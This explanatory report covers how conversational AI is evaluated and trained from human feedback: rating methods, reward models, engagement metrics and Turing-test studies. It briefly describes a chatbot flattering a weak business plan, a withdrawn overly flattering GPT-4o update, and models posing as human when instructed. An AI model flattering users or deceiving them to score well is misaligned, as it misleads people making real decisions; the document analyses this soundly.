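# Judging open-ended conversation and learning from sparse human feedback

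## How does a conversation differ from a game with a score?

A conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person writes or says. Developers build these systems on language models, which are programs that predict text, and then adjust them so that people find the replies more useful. Much of that adjustment uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries something, receives a number for how well it went, and shifts towards whatever got higher numbers.

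In a scored environment, a fixed rule computes the score. A chess program wins or loses, and code passes its tests or fails them. A conversation about a career or a bereavement has no such rule, so the score has to come from people or from something that stands in for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed around problems whose goals are hard to specify (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). People can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they can't write a formula for the difference.

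### One game of Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the Go program AlphaGo. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1, in a match that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts. The 2016 paper's account of how AlphaGo was trained uses most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

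In Go, the state is the position on the board, and an action is placing a stone. The policy is the rule that gives each legal move in a position a probability, perhaps 40% for one point and 3% for its neighbour. An episode is one complete attempt, here a whole game. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. AlphaGo's reward was zero after every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, regardless of what anyone watching thought of its play.

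A game's result is a crude measure of any one move, because a strong player wins from many positions whatever the next move is. Reinforcement learning therefore often uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than a baseline. If a program wins 60 games in 100 from a certain position, and a win earns 1 and a loss −1, its average reward there is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If one move leads to 70 wins in 100, the average reward after that move is 0.4, so its advantage is 0.2. Training should make moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

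Go is still a hard game. Silver and colleagues put the number of legal moves at about 250 per position and the length of a game at about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences. But all of the difficulty is in finding good moves, since working out who won a finished game takes only simple arithmetic.

### Advice on a letter

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she fell out with an old friend two years ago over a loan, and asks for help writing to the friend. It isn't obvious what would count as winning in this conversation.

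One possible score is the friend's answer to the letter. It may arrive weeks later or never, and it depends at least as much on the friend as on the letter, so a clumsy letter may mend the friendship and a graceful one may not. The user's own satisfaction is available sooner, but she may be happiest with a draft that flatters her side of the quarrel. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, concluded that open-domain conversation, meaning talk on any subject, has no natural reward, and they treated the choice of a good training signal as an open problem.

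A conversation also has no fixed end. A user who leaves after one draft may have got what she needed, or she may have given up. Researchers who want comparable conversations have to impose an ending. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had paid participants recruited online open every chat with the same greeting and stop once each side had spoken six times. This is sensible for an experiment, but few people seeking advice would talk that way.

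A request can also have many good replies. The system could write a draft, ask what the friend said at the time, suggest a telephone call, or advise the user to wait a month. Go positions often have several good moves too, but the final result provides a way to judge any of them, including a move that no expert had considered. A conversation has no such result. One substitute is to compare the system's reply with a reference reply that a person wrote, but this works poorly because, as Smith and colleagues point out, many replies would suit a given moment in a dialogue, while the test data usually hold only one. A suggestion to telephone would share hardly any words with a reference draft and might still be the better advice.

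The user's aims may also change during the conversation. She may start out wanting her money back and decide by the eighth message that she would rather apologise, so a draft that suited her at the second message no longer does. The system may even have caused the change by asking a good question. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning developed on the assumption that a given action in a given state earns a fixed return, whereas human preferences change with experience. In principle, one could treat the user's current aim as part of the state, like the position of the stones, but nobody can observe it directly, and she may not know it herself.

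### Three kinds of dialogue

Many dialogues have something close to a score. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) divides the field into task-oriented systems, question-answering systems and conversational agents, and ties the evaluation method to the system's job.

Booking a restaurant table is a task with a checkable result. If a user wants a moderately priced Italian restaurant near the museum on Friday at eight, an evaluator can compare the booking with those constraints. The task success rate is the share of dialogues that meet the user's constraints. Deriu and colleagues describe the ideal dialogue of this kind as one that reaches the user's goal in as few interactions as possible.

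Question answering covers requests with a known answer, such as the boiling point of ethanol. The measure is correctness, which a program can often check by looking for an exact match or an overlap of words with the right answer. Smith and colleagues observe that matching works less easily when a question calls for a long, free-form answer, so a request to explain the causes of a war is already somewhat like conversation.

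The letter to the friend is a case of open-ended conversation, which has no set task or structure. Length also means something different here. Taking twenty messages to book a table is a failure, but twenty messages about a broken friendship could be time well spent, or could show that the user cannot get the system to understand her. Deriu and colleagues report that designers of conversational agents generally want longer dialogues because they are trying to imitate social interaction, but the number of messages doesn't show whether the user was helped or misunderstood.

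A general-purpose assistant gets all three kinds, sometimes within a single chat. The user may stop to ask for the friend's postcode, have the system add a reminder to her calendar, and then return to the wording of the second paragraph. An automatic check could cover the postcode and the reminder, but the paragraph would still need a judge.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker for the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a reply with a probability of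 0.01. In this sense a language model is a policy, just as AlphaGo's rule for moves is. Training alters the model's parameters, the many internal numbers from which it computes the probabilities. Say that the model writes four drafts of the letter and they receive scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their average is 3, so the last draft has an advantage of +1 and the first an advantage of −1. The training program then changes the parameters in proportion to

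advantage × (the direction that makes this reply more likely).

The best draft becomes somewhat more probable, the worst somewhat less, and the probabilities of the middle two barely change. The same parameters produce every other reply, so training the model to write a warmer letter can also make its answers to unrelated requests warmer.

In Go, the rules determine the reward, but a language model's reward comes from an outside evaluator. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual evaluator, a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements to predict which replies people would prefer.

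A game of Go has many moves, but in the most common form of RLHF, an episode consists of one request and one reply. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the request as the only state and the complete reply as the only action. Lambert lists this among the main departures from standard reinforcement learning, where each action helps determine the next state. In the example of the letter, the episode ends when the evaluator scores the draft, so it leaves out the user's response, in which she might have said that she wants to apologise after all. Developers can treat a conversation of many turns as one longer episode, but they must then work out which turn deserves credit for the result.

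### Feedback that is sparse and feedback that is noisy

Relying on people brings two difficulties. Feedback is sparse when judgements cover only a few replies, or come only once for a whole conversation. Suppose that the user receives twelve replies about her letter, presses a thumbs-up button under the last one and closes the window. That click is the only feedback on all twelve, including the question that changed her mind and the draft that got the friend's name wrong. Asking her to rate every reply would yield more information, but Roller and colleagues warn that repeated requests for ratings are cumbersome and make the conversation less fluid.

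Feedback is noisy when another person, or the same person on another day, would often have given a different judgement. A user might give a draft 2 out of 5 after a bad day at work, then give the same draft 4 the next morning. Satisfaction inferred from a user's words is noisy too. Roller and colleagues note that a negative message may reflect something upsetting that happened outside the conversation, in which case the system should offer sympathy and has no mistake to correct.

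Feedback can be very sparse without having this kind of noise. A game of Go yields one number for about 150 moves, but anyone who recounts the finished board gets the same result. A panel that rated every reply in a conversation from 1 to 5 would produce plentiful feedback of doubtful reliability. Sparse feedback calls for judging more replies, whereas noisy feedback calls for judging the same reply several times. Go programs can make up for sparseness by playing themselves, and Silver and colleagues used 30 million such games to train one part of AlphaGo. With human judges, the two needs compete for the same money, since time spent on a second opinion of one draft can't be spent judging another. Repeated judgements average out moods and slips, but they don't remove a preference that nearly all the judges share, such as one for longer letters.

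### From choices to scores

Some of the noise comes from the rating scale. To give a Likert rating, a mark on a short fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5, the judge has to compare a reply with a standard in her head. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were less reliable at this than at telling two things apart. They add that the first system a judge sees can affect the marks she gives to later ones. The alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two drafts of the letter and picks the better one.

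A choice is not yet a number, though, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often judges will prefer one item to the other. If draft A has the score a and draft B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where exp(a) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. With equal scores the choice is an even bet. If A's score is higher by 1, the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. The other 27% of choices do not count as mistakes, because the model expects judges to disagree at that rate when two drafts are that close.

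Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, collecting many choices and looking for the scores that would make those choices most probable. If 73 judges in 100 pick draft A, the best estimate is that A's score is about 1 higher than the other draft's. Researchers can score whole conversational systems this way, or single replies as a step towards a reward model.

Each draft gets one score for all judges, so the scores can't distinguish an even split from indifference. If half the judges want the user to apologise and half want her to stand firm, the two drafts come out level, as they would if nobody cared either way. The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both a and b leaves the probability unchanged, so a high score means only that a draft did well against its rivals. The less tactless of two tactless letters, for example, wins the comparison. Lambert makes the same point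 about the data behind reward models, where the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown.

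## What counts as success in an open-ended conversation?

Researchers and companies have defined a good conversation as one in which the system passes for human, satisfies the user, keeps her talking, gives replies with certain qualities, leaves her better off, or follows rules that its developer has published. The same two replies can rank in opposite orders under different definitions, so a system that improves by one definition may get worse by another.

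### Passing for human

The oldest definition comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He meant this to replace the question of whether machines can think, which is different from whether they are good to talk to.

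In the modern version, a judge chats with a person and a language model at the same time and decides which is the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, reached 23%. In a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, GPT-5 reached 59%.

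The language models got these results only when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. When they were told only that they were in a Turing test, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. The models had the same knowledge and abilities in both cases, so the difference came from their manner. Judges also tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a system can improve its score by becoming less useful. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying", and Bergen says that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

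In *Conversational AI*, Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) explain that Amazon decided against the Turing test for its chatbot competition because users knew they were talking to a machine and the aim was to give them the best conversation possible. Roller and colleagues also set the test aside. They want a system that people would on average prefer to a human partner, which they think is easier than fooling people into believing it is human.

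### Predicting satisfaction

A company that runs a telephone timetable service may simply want to know whether callers are satisfied. It can survey them, but it would then need a new survey for every change to the system. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to predict satisfaction from things that an evaluator can count. Their formula sets success at the task against the costs of the dialogue:

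Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for task success. For a timetable enquiry, the evaluator lists the facts that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the two cities and the time of the train, and checks what they actually exchanged against the correct values. Kappa is the share of correct values, adjusted for guessing:

κ = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

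A system that gets 79.5% of the values right, when chance would give 7.9%, has a κ of 0.777. Each c measures the effort a conversation took, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair a misunderstanding. N converts every measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that counts and proportions are on the same scale. The weights α and w set how much each measure matters.

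Linear regression sets the weights. It finds the values that bring the formula as close as possible to the satisfaction that users reported in a survey. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented dialogues, eight for each of two systems. System A checks what it has heard with yes-or-no questions. System B works its guess into the next question, which is quicker. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and the number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls almost in step with repairs. System A's success is about 0.24 standard deviations above the average, but its repairs are about 0.69 above, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. System B gets +0.44. The system that got more journeys right comes out behind, because these imaginary callers disliked repairs so much. (With only 16 dialogues, the difference falls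 short of the usual standard of statistical significance.)

Once the weights are known, a developer can score further dialogues without surveying anyone. But Walker and colleagues warn against using the weights for other systems or tasks. Deriu and colleagues report that when researchers fitted the formula to one system and tested it on another, its predictions were much better for some systems than for others. The method also didn't distinguish between groups of users. A nervous first-time caller may welcome the yes-or-no questions that irritate a commuter, and one set of weights can't represent both preferences.

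Even within a task, κ doesn't measure whether one correct solution may be better than another, as in Walker and colleagues' example of an express train and a slow one. The letter to the estranged friend is harder to judge because nobody can write down the correct values in advance. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward models used in RLHF also predict human judgements by regression. A reward model can work from the text of a reply, so it needs no list of correct values, but it learns what people approved of, whether or not they were right to approve.

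### Keeping people talking

In Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, university teams built "socialbots" that chatted with owners of Alexa devices about subjects such as sport and films. Ram and colleagues wanted the conversations to be coherent, relevant and interesting, and to keep users engaged for as long as possible. At the end of a chat, users rated how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again, from one to five stars. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that the average rating in the first competition was 2.76 early on and 3.16 just before the finals.

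The competition's ultimate target was much higher. According to Amazon Science, a panel of judges had to give a socialbot at least 4.0 out of 5 and find that at least two-thirds of their conversations with it stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023) reports that no team had reached this target by September 2023, after five rounds of the competition.

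This target depends on more than length, since 20 minutes of misunderstanding would not count. It also suits small talk, where the conversation itself is the point. But the six-minute conversation in which the woman gets a good letter and leaves to post it would count as a failure.

Return visits have a similar weakness. She might come back because the first letter worked, because it didn't, or because she now finds it easier to talk to the chatbot than to her friends. Roller and colleagues object that dialogue length and frequency of use measure the ability to create a "sticky habit", not the quality of the interaction. The Alexa question about speaking again partly avoids this problem by asking for an opinion, but someone can look forward to another conversation that does her no good.

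### Qualities of the replies

Another approach is to judge the replies themselves. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, proposed the Sensibleness and Specificity Average. Human judges decide whether each reply makes sense in context and whether it is specific to that context, and the score is the average of the two percentages. If 90% of a system's replies are sensible and 60% are specific, it scores 75%. The best end-to-end trained version of Meena scored 72%, compared with 86% for an average person.

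The average includes specificity because a chatbot could otherwise do well by saying "That's interesting" to everything. Yet people in the same tests scored much lower on specificity than on sensibleness, and a vague reply is sometimes the right one. For example, "That must have hurt" would fit thousands of conversations, including the one about the lost friend. The average also hides differences between systems. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, had the same average, though Mitsuku's replies were more often sensible and Cleverbot's were more often specific.

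In 2020, Sarah Finch and Jinho Choi surveyed the qualities that researchers had asked judges to rate and reduced them to eight: consistency, emotion understanding, engagingness, grammaticality, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality. Finch, Finch and Choi acknowledge in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) that the earlier work had not tested whether the eight measures could detect differences between systems or were distinct from one another. The list also omits accuracy, and its inclusion of overall quality leaves part of the definition of success to each judge.

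Newer lists add qualities such as empathy and trust, but judges aren't necessarily rating what those names suggest. To train a model on three sets of dialogues rated with different lists, Elizabeth and colleagues treated ratings of "likeable" as ratings of empathy and ratings of "consistent" as ratings of trust. This may be a reasonable way to get enough data, but a flatterer can be likeable without understanding anyone, and a system can be consistent without being trustworthy if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

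### Leaving the user better off

People usually ask for advice because they want some later benefit, such as a finished letter, a calmer state of mind or a wiser decision. Later benefit is how much better the user's life goes than it would have gone without the conversation. Immediate approval is how she judges a reply when she reads it. The two often agree, since useful advice is generally welcome, but a user may also like a reply that misleads her or dislike one that is right.

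*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a change in the state of the user, who is played by a language model. After each reply, this simulated user updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for its relationship with the system, including trust. For each number, every scenario sets a starting point (scored 0), a realistic good result (+1) and a clear failure (−1). Suppose anger starts at 75, with 35 as the good result and 95 as the failure. If it ends at 55, halfway to the good result, the emotion score is +0.5. If it ends at 85, halfway to the failure, the score is −0.5. The final score is a weighted average of the emotion and relationship scores.

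In some of the scenarios, the user presses the system to give up a boundary it should keep. The system succeeds if it holds firm and reduces the user's frustration enough for the conversation to continue, even if the user is still dissatisfied with the refusal. Zhu and colleagues found that the 15 models they tested were good at giving support and building rapport but struggled with these scenarios.

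The simulated user has no life after the chat, however, so the final numbers can't reflect whether the friend answers the letter or a decision turns out badly. Even with real people, a better mood at the end of a conversation is still close to immediate approval. To separate immediate approval from later results, researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of a system, ask for a rating straight away, and check on the same people weeks later. If the version with the better ratings also led to better results, developers could rely more on the ratings. Some results are easy to check, such as whether the user finished her letter. Decisions are harder to judge because a sensible one can turn out badly by chance, so researchers would need many users for the luck to average out.

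### Following a published specification

A developer can also publish a specification of how its system should behave and count a reply as good if it follows the specification. The specification might require the system to point out serious risks even when the user hasn't asked about them. An evaluator can then fail a reply that leaves out such a risk, even if the user loved it. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them.

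Conformity to a developer's rules is a good measure of success only if the rules are good. A developer may leave out something that matters to users, or write a rule that serves the company better than it serves users. A reply can also follow every rule without being helpful. General rules need interpretation too. "Be honest" and "be kind" may both apply to feedback on a bad first draft, and two evaluators can disagree about how much criticism the rules allow.

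### Praise for a weak business plan

Suppose a man plans to spend £30,000 of his savings on a coffee van outside a railway station. His plan assumes sales of 200 cups a day, but only 250 passengers use the station. He asks a chatbot to tell him what is great about the idea. A flattering reply calls the plan inspired and says his passion will make it succeed. A candid reply says the location has some appeal, points out that four in five passengers would have to buy a cup every day, and suggests hiring a van for a week before buying one.

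The table assumes that he enjoys the first reply and complains about the second, but then takes its advice.

| Definition | Flattering reply | Candid reply | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for human | A friend might say it | A friend might say it | Neither |
| Predicted satisfaction | 1.18 | −1.18 | Flattering |
| Willingness to talk again | 5 stars | 3 stars | Flattering |
| Sensibleness and specificity | 50%: sensible, but would suit any plan | 100%: sensible and specific | Candid |
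| The eight dimensions | Stronger on engagingness | Stronger on informativeness | Depends on the weights |
| Mood when the chat ends | Better | Worse | Flattering |
| Savings a year later | Spent on a van with too few customers | Mostly intact | Candid |
| A specification that requires warnings of serious risk | Fails | Passes | Candid |

The figures for predicted satisfaction are based on the weights from the invented timetable data and on the assumption that the task was to give praise. If the flattering reply is one standard deviation above average on success and one below on repairs, it scores 0.40 + 0.78 = 1.18. The candid reply, with the opposite values, scores −1.18. If the evaluator instead decides that the task was to assess the plan, the candid reply scores higher on task success, though the man's complaint still counts against it.

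Some of the other rows could change too. The flatterer could praise the plan's yellow van and cinnamon buns, which would make it specific enough to score 100%. The man might argue with the candid reply for half an hour, making that conversation the longer one. But more detailed praise would not bring more passengers to the station. Real systems can go wrong in this way. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that was overly flattering.

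### Whose judgement should count?

The man's own judgement at the time deserves considerable weight. It is his money, and he may know things he hasn't typed, such as that he can afford to lose it or has already decided and wants encouragement. An evaluator who overrules him may be replacing his aims with her own. The Alexa ratings came from the people who had held the conversations, so they reflected how the chats felt to them. But the man also has the strongest wish to hear that the plan is good.

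A year later he will know how the van did, and he can judge the advice by more than his hopes. If the van failed, he may wish that someone had shown him the arithmetic. But hindsight can also mislead him. A new housing estate might have doubled the number of passengers, and he would then remember the flattery as good advice. If he followed the candid advice and never bought the van, he can't know what he avoided, and he may resent the chatbot for talking him out of it.

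An expert, perhaps someone who has run a café, could spot the problem immediately, without waiting a year or being misled by luck. Expert judgement is therefore especially valuable where mistakes are serious and users can't easily detect them. But the expert knows less about what the man wants from life. He might accept a modest loss for a year of working outdoors, and experience running a café can't settle whether that is a good trade.

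An outside rater has neither the expert's knowledge nor the man's stake in the answer. But nobody is flattering her, and she can apply the same instructions to hundreds of conversations. Finch and colleagues relied on outsiders to judge chats that students had held with four chatbots. In the Alexa Prize, public ratings helped choose the finalists, and a panel of judges decided whether a finalist had met the 20-minute target. An outsider may also notice risks to people who aren't in the conversation, such as a partner who owns half of the savings. However, she may reward a confident tone if she doesn't compare the 200 cups with the 250 passengers.

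## How do people rate conversations, and which method tells systems apart?

After defining success, a developer still has to decide what to ask the judges and when to ask it. A good method should reveal a real difference between two systems without hundreds of hours of paid work, a property researchers call sensitivity. Sensitivity depends heavily on how the systems differ, so a method that separates one pair of chatbots almost perfectly can be nearly useless on another.

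### Four decisions

Suppose the developer wants to compare two versions of the assistant that helped with the letter to the estranged friend. A judge can rate each version from 1 to 5 or pick the better one. Comparisons avoid some of the noise of a rating scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly as versions are added, reaching 45 with ten versions.

The developer can ask for a turn-level judgement after every reply or a dialogue-level judgement at the end. Turn-level judgements show where a conversation went wrong. But a question about the friend's name that is sensible the first time is annoying the third time, and a judge who concentrates on one reply at a time may miss the repetition.

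The judge may be the person who had the conversation or someone who reads it afterwards. When readers judge, researchers can reuse old transcripts and compare a new system with one they tested years ago. Some researchers save more time by having a chatbot talk to itself (self-chat) and showing readers the transcript. Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about self-chats because no person steers them. They also think people may find it harder to rate any conversation they took no part in.

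The developer also has to choose the judges. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are easy to recruit, and other researchers can repeat studies that use them. According to Smith and colleagues, trained experts agree with each other more and can distinguish systems more clearly, but they are harder to find. People who want to use a system have more natural conversations with it, but researchers have less control over the experiment and may end up serving the needs of a product.

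### Five methods and four related chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared five rating methods on chatbots from Facebook's BlenderBot family. The main chatbot, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters. It was trained first on posts from the discussion site Reddit and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on conversations that researchers had collected for training chatbots. The other three chatbots each differed from it in one main respect. One had no minimum reply length and so tended to give shorter replies, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had no fine-tuning on conversations.

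In the pairwise per-turn method, a crowdworker chatted while playing a character described in two sentences. After each message, she saw two possible replies, one from each chatbot, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued with the reply she picked. In the pairwise per-dialogue method, a worker read two finished conversations side by side and chose between the chatbots. Smith and colleagues ran this method twice, once with conversations between a person and a chatbot and once with self-chats.

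The other two methods used the same task. A worker talked to one chatbot, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. To compare these results with the pairwise ones, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew random ratings of two chatbots and counted how often BlenderBot3B scored higher.

The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won when the question was which chatbot sounded more human. A result of 50% would mean the method found no difference.

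| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller chatbot | Against the chatbot without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole chats with a person | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Pairwise, whole self-chats | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| One chatbot, per turn | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| One chatbot, rating at the end | 59% | 66% | 73% |

No method leads in every column. The largest gap is in the last column, where workers who chose between replies during a chat favoured the fine-tuned chatbot 93% of the time, while readers of whole conversations barely favoured it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the other chatbot's replies often made little sense in context. This would be obvious to someone waiting for an answer but easier to miss in a finished transcript. In their written reasons, workers who chose the fine-tuned chatbot often mentioned whether a reply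 followed from what they had said, which supports this explanation.

The 93% is partly a result of how Smith and colleagues counted. They left out the first reply and awarded each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the remaining five turns, so winning three turns was enough to win the whole conversation. When they averaged over the same turns instead, the figure was 84%. That is still far above 54%, so the counting rule explains only part of the gap.

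All three pairwise methods were much better than the single-chatbot ones at telling apart systems that differed in reply length. A worker who sees two conversations side by side can easily see that one chatbot writes more. Workers who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed" and "information", but some who chose the shorter ones praised them for being simple and direct. A developer who relies on side-by-side comparisons may therefore learn mostly which system writes more, and if most judges prefer longer replies, that system will win even when the extra words add nothing.

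The two sizes of chatbot were the hardest to tell apart. End-of-chat ratings did best, at 66% on humanness and 60% on overall preference, but the methods' results were closer together than in the other comparisons. Smith and colleagues expected the larger chatbot, BlenderBot3B, to be better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better method. However, earlier work had found no statistically significant difference between the two chatbots in self-chats. If the larger one was hardly any better, the methods that gave results near 50% may have been right.

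Comparing one pair of chatbots on one question took 5.73 hours of work with the per-turn method and 6.03 with the per-dialogue method. Single-chatbot ratings took 4.39 hours per chatbot, but that covered all three questions Smith and colleagues asked, which were about preference, humanness and interestingness. Answering all three about one pair of chatbots would take about 17 hours with per-turn comparisons and about 9 with single-chatbot ratings. A method that takes fewer hours for the same number of ratings can still take more overall if its results are so close to 50% that researchers need many more ratings to be sure of a difference.

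### Taking part and reading along

If people notice nonsense more easily when they are in the conversation, it matters whether a judge chats with a system or only reads its replies. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) compared these two approaches in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*. In static evaluation, a judge reads a few lines of an existing dialogue and a chatbot's reply to them. In interactive evaluation, the judge talks to the chatbot herself. They give the example of a chatbot that apologised when told it was weird, which was a reasonable reply on its own. In a live conversation, the same chatbot had already answered a user who felt sad with a flat "no" and then apologised repeatedly, so another apology added to the repetition.

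Ghandeharioun and colleagues added training to three chatbot designs to help each one keep track of emotion and meaning. People who chatted with the original and modified versions gave the modified ones significantly higher scores overall. The results were much less clear in the static evaluation, where crowdworkers compared pairs of single replies. They rated between 27% and 39% of the pairs as ties, and in one comparison the modified chatbot won 36.9% of the time and lost 36.6%. The workers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

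The live participants gave ratings while the readers chose between two replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of taking part. The clear result among live participants also came from pooling 565 ratings across all the chatbots. Still, a trial by Finch and colleagues provides further evidence that single replies can mislead. Students held longer conversations with six chatbots. Two of the six could produce reasonable single replies but averaged only 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5, and Finch and colleagues dropped them because they could not sustain a satisfying conversation.

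Participants have weaknesses as judges too. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films between Alexa users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. Users had rated how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% gave it the top mark of five, which leaves little room to distinguish a good conversation from a very good one. When an expert rated 50 of these top-marked conversations, 27 received four or less.

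Two researchers then read about 400 pairs of conversations and judged which one would make a user more likely to return. They agreed closely with each other, but their choice contradicted the users' own ratings in roughly a third of the pairs. The size of the gap between the users' ratings made a large difference:

| Gap between the two users' ratings | Pairs in which the experts disagreed |
|---|---|
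| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

Coin tosses would disagree with the experts half the time, so a one-point gap is very weak evidence of which of two conversations was better. This is partly because the two ratings normally came from different people, and one person's 4 may be another's 5. However, the table doesn't show that the experts were right, since they were guessing how somebody else felt. Liang and colleagues accept that many noisy ratings together can show which of two systems is better on average. The noise is a problem when a developer wants to find the individual conversations that went badly.

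Experts and the public may agree on which systems are better even when they use the scale differently. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, describe such a case from the first Alexa Prize. Scores from Amazon employees and ordinary users had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum, although the employees' average rating was 20% lower. Ji and colleagues add that the correlation is hard to interpret because the published account does not say how many judgements it was based on.

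### First impressions, last turns and harsh markers

Ratings can also depend on when in the conversation judges give them. When workers compared BlenderBot3B with a smaller related model, they preferred BlenderBot3B's first reply only 26% of the time, but its second reply 56% of the time. A test that stopped after one exchange would therefore have made the smaller chatbot look much better. Smith and colleagues think BlenderBot3B did worse at first because it less often answered "Hi!" with a greeting.

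The last few replies can have too much influence on a final rating. Smith and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly a worker's rating of each turn predicted their final rating. Later turns generally had more weight, which suggests a recency effect, where people remember best what they have just read. The effect tends to be stronger when people give their judgement immediately. An assistant that misunderstood the quarrel for ten messages and then wrote a graceful closing paragraph might therefore get a better rating than the whole conversation deserved. But later replies might instead matter more because they show whether the chatbot has followed the conversation, and the regression can't rule this out.

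Ghandeharioun and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect. When they compared the 100 best-rated and 100 worst-rated conversations, a bad first impression seemed to lower the overall rating. Both findings can be true because Ghandeharioun's participants could leave soon after a poor start, and many left after expressing negative feelings, whereas Smith and colleagues made everyone continue for six turns.

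Smith and colleagues also found that their single-chatbot scores depended strongly on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were available. A developer who tests one version on Monday and another on Thursday may unknowingly be comparing two groups of workers. Smith and colleagues therefore tested all four chatbots at the same time. For the pairwise methods, they spread the work over several weeks.

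Ji and colleagues tried to correct for differences between judges more directly. Each crowdworker chatted with several chatbots and, after each conversation, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with statements such as that the chatbot was fun or kept repeating itself. Ji and colleagues then standardised the scores, as Walker and colleagues did with their measures of a dialogue, but separately for each worker. If a generous worker averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a harsh one averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, then a 90 from the first and a 60 from the second both become +1.

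Standardising can't help with workers who click at random, so Ji and colleagues also included a deliberately bad chatbot. It picked replies at random from other conversations and replaced some of the words with words from elsewhere. Workers' ratings counted only if they gave it significantly lower marks than the real chatbots. This test also catches workers who give everything a high mark, who would pass the more common check using examples known to be good. In the first round, 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second, 139 of 248 did.

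The second round repeated the first to see whether the results would hold. Across ten chatbots, the average overall scores from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.969. Scores for the statement about whether the chatbot was obviously a machine were less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.646. Individual workers' ratings agreed less closely than the averages did, as expected with noisy ratings.

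A correlation of 0.969 is high, but the ten chatbots differed widely in quality, which makes their order easier to reproduce. When Ji and colleagues tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold, the two rounds gave the same result for 82% of the pairs. Screening workers with the bad chatbot removes inattentive ones but doesn't show whether the rest can judge fine differences. A second round also wouldn't reveal a bias that both groups of workers share, such as a preference for long replies.

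### Labelling what the chatbot did

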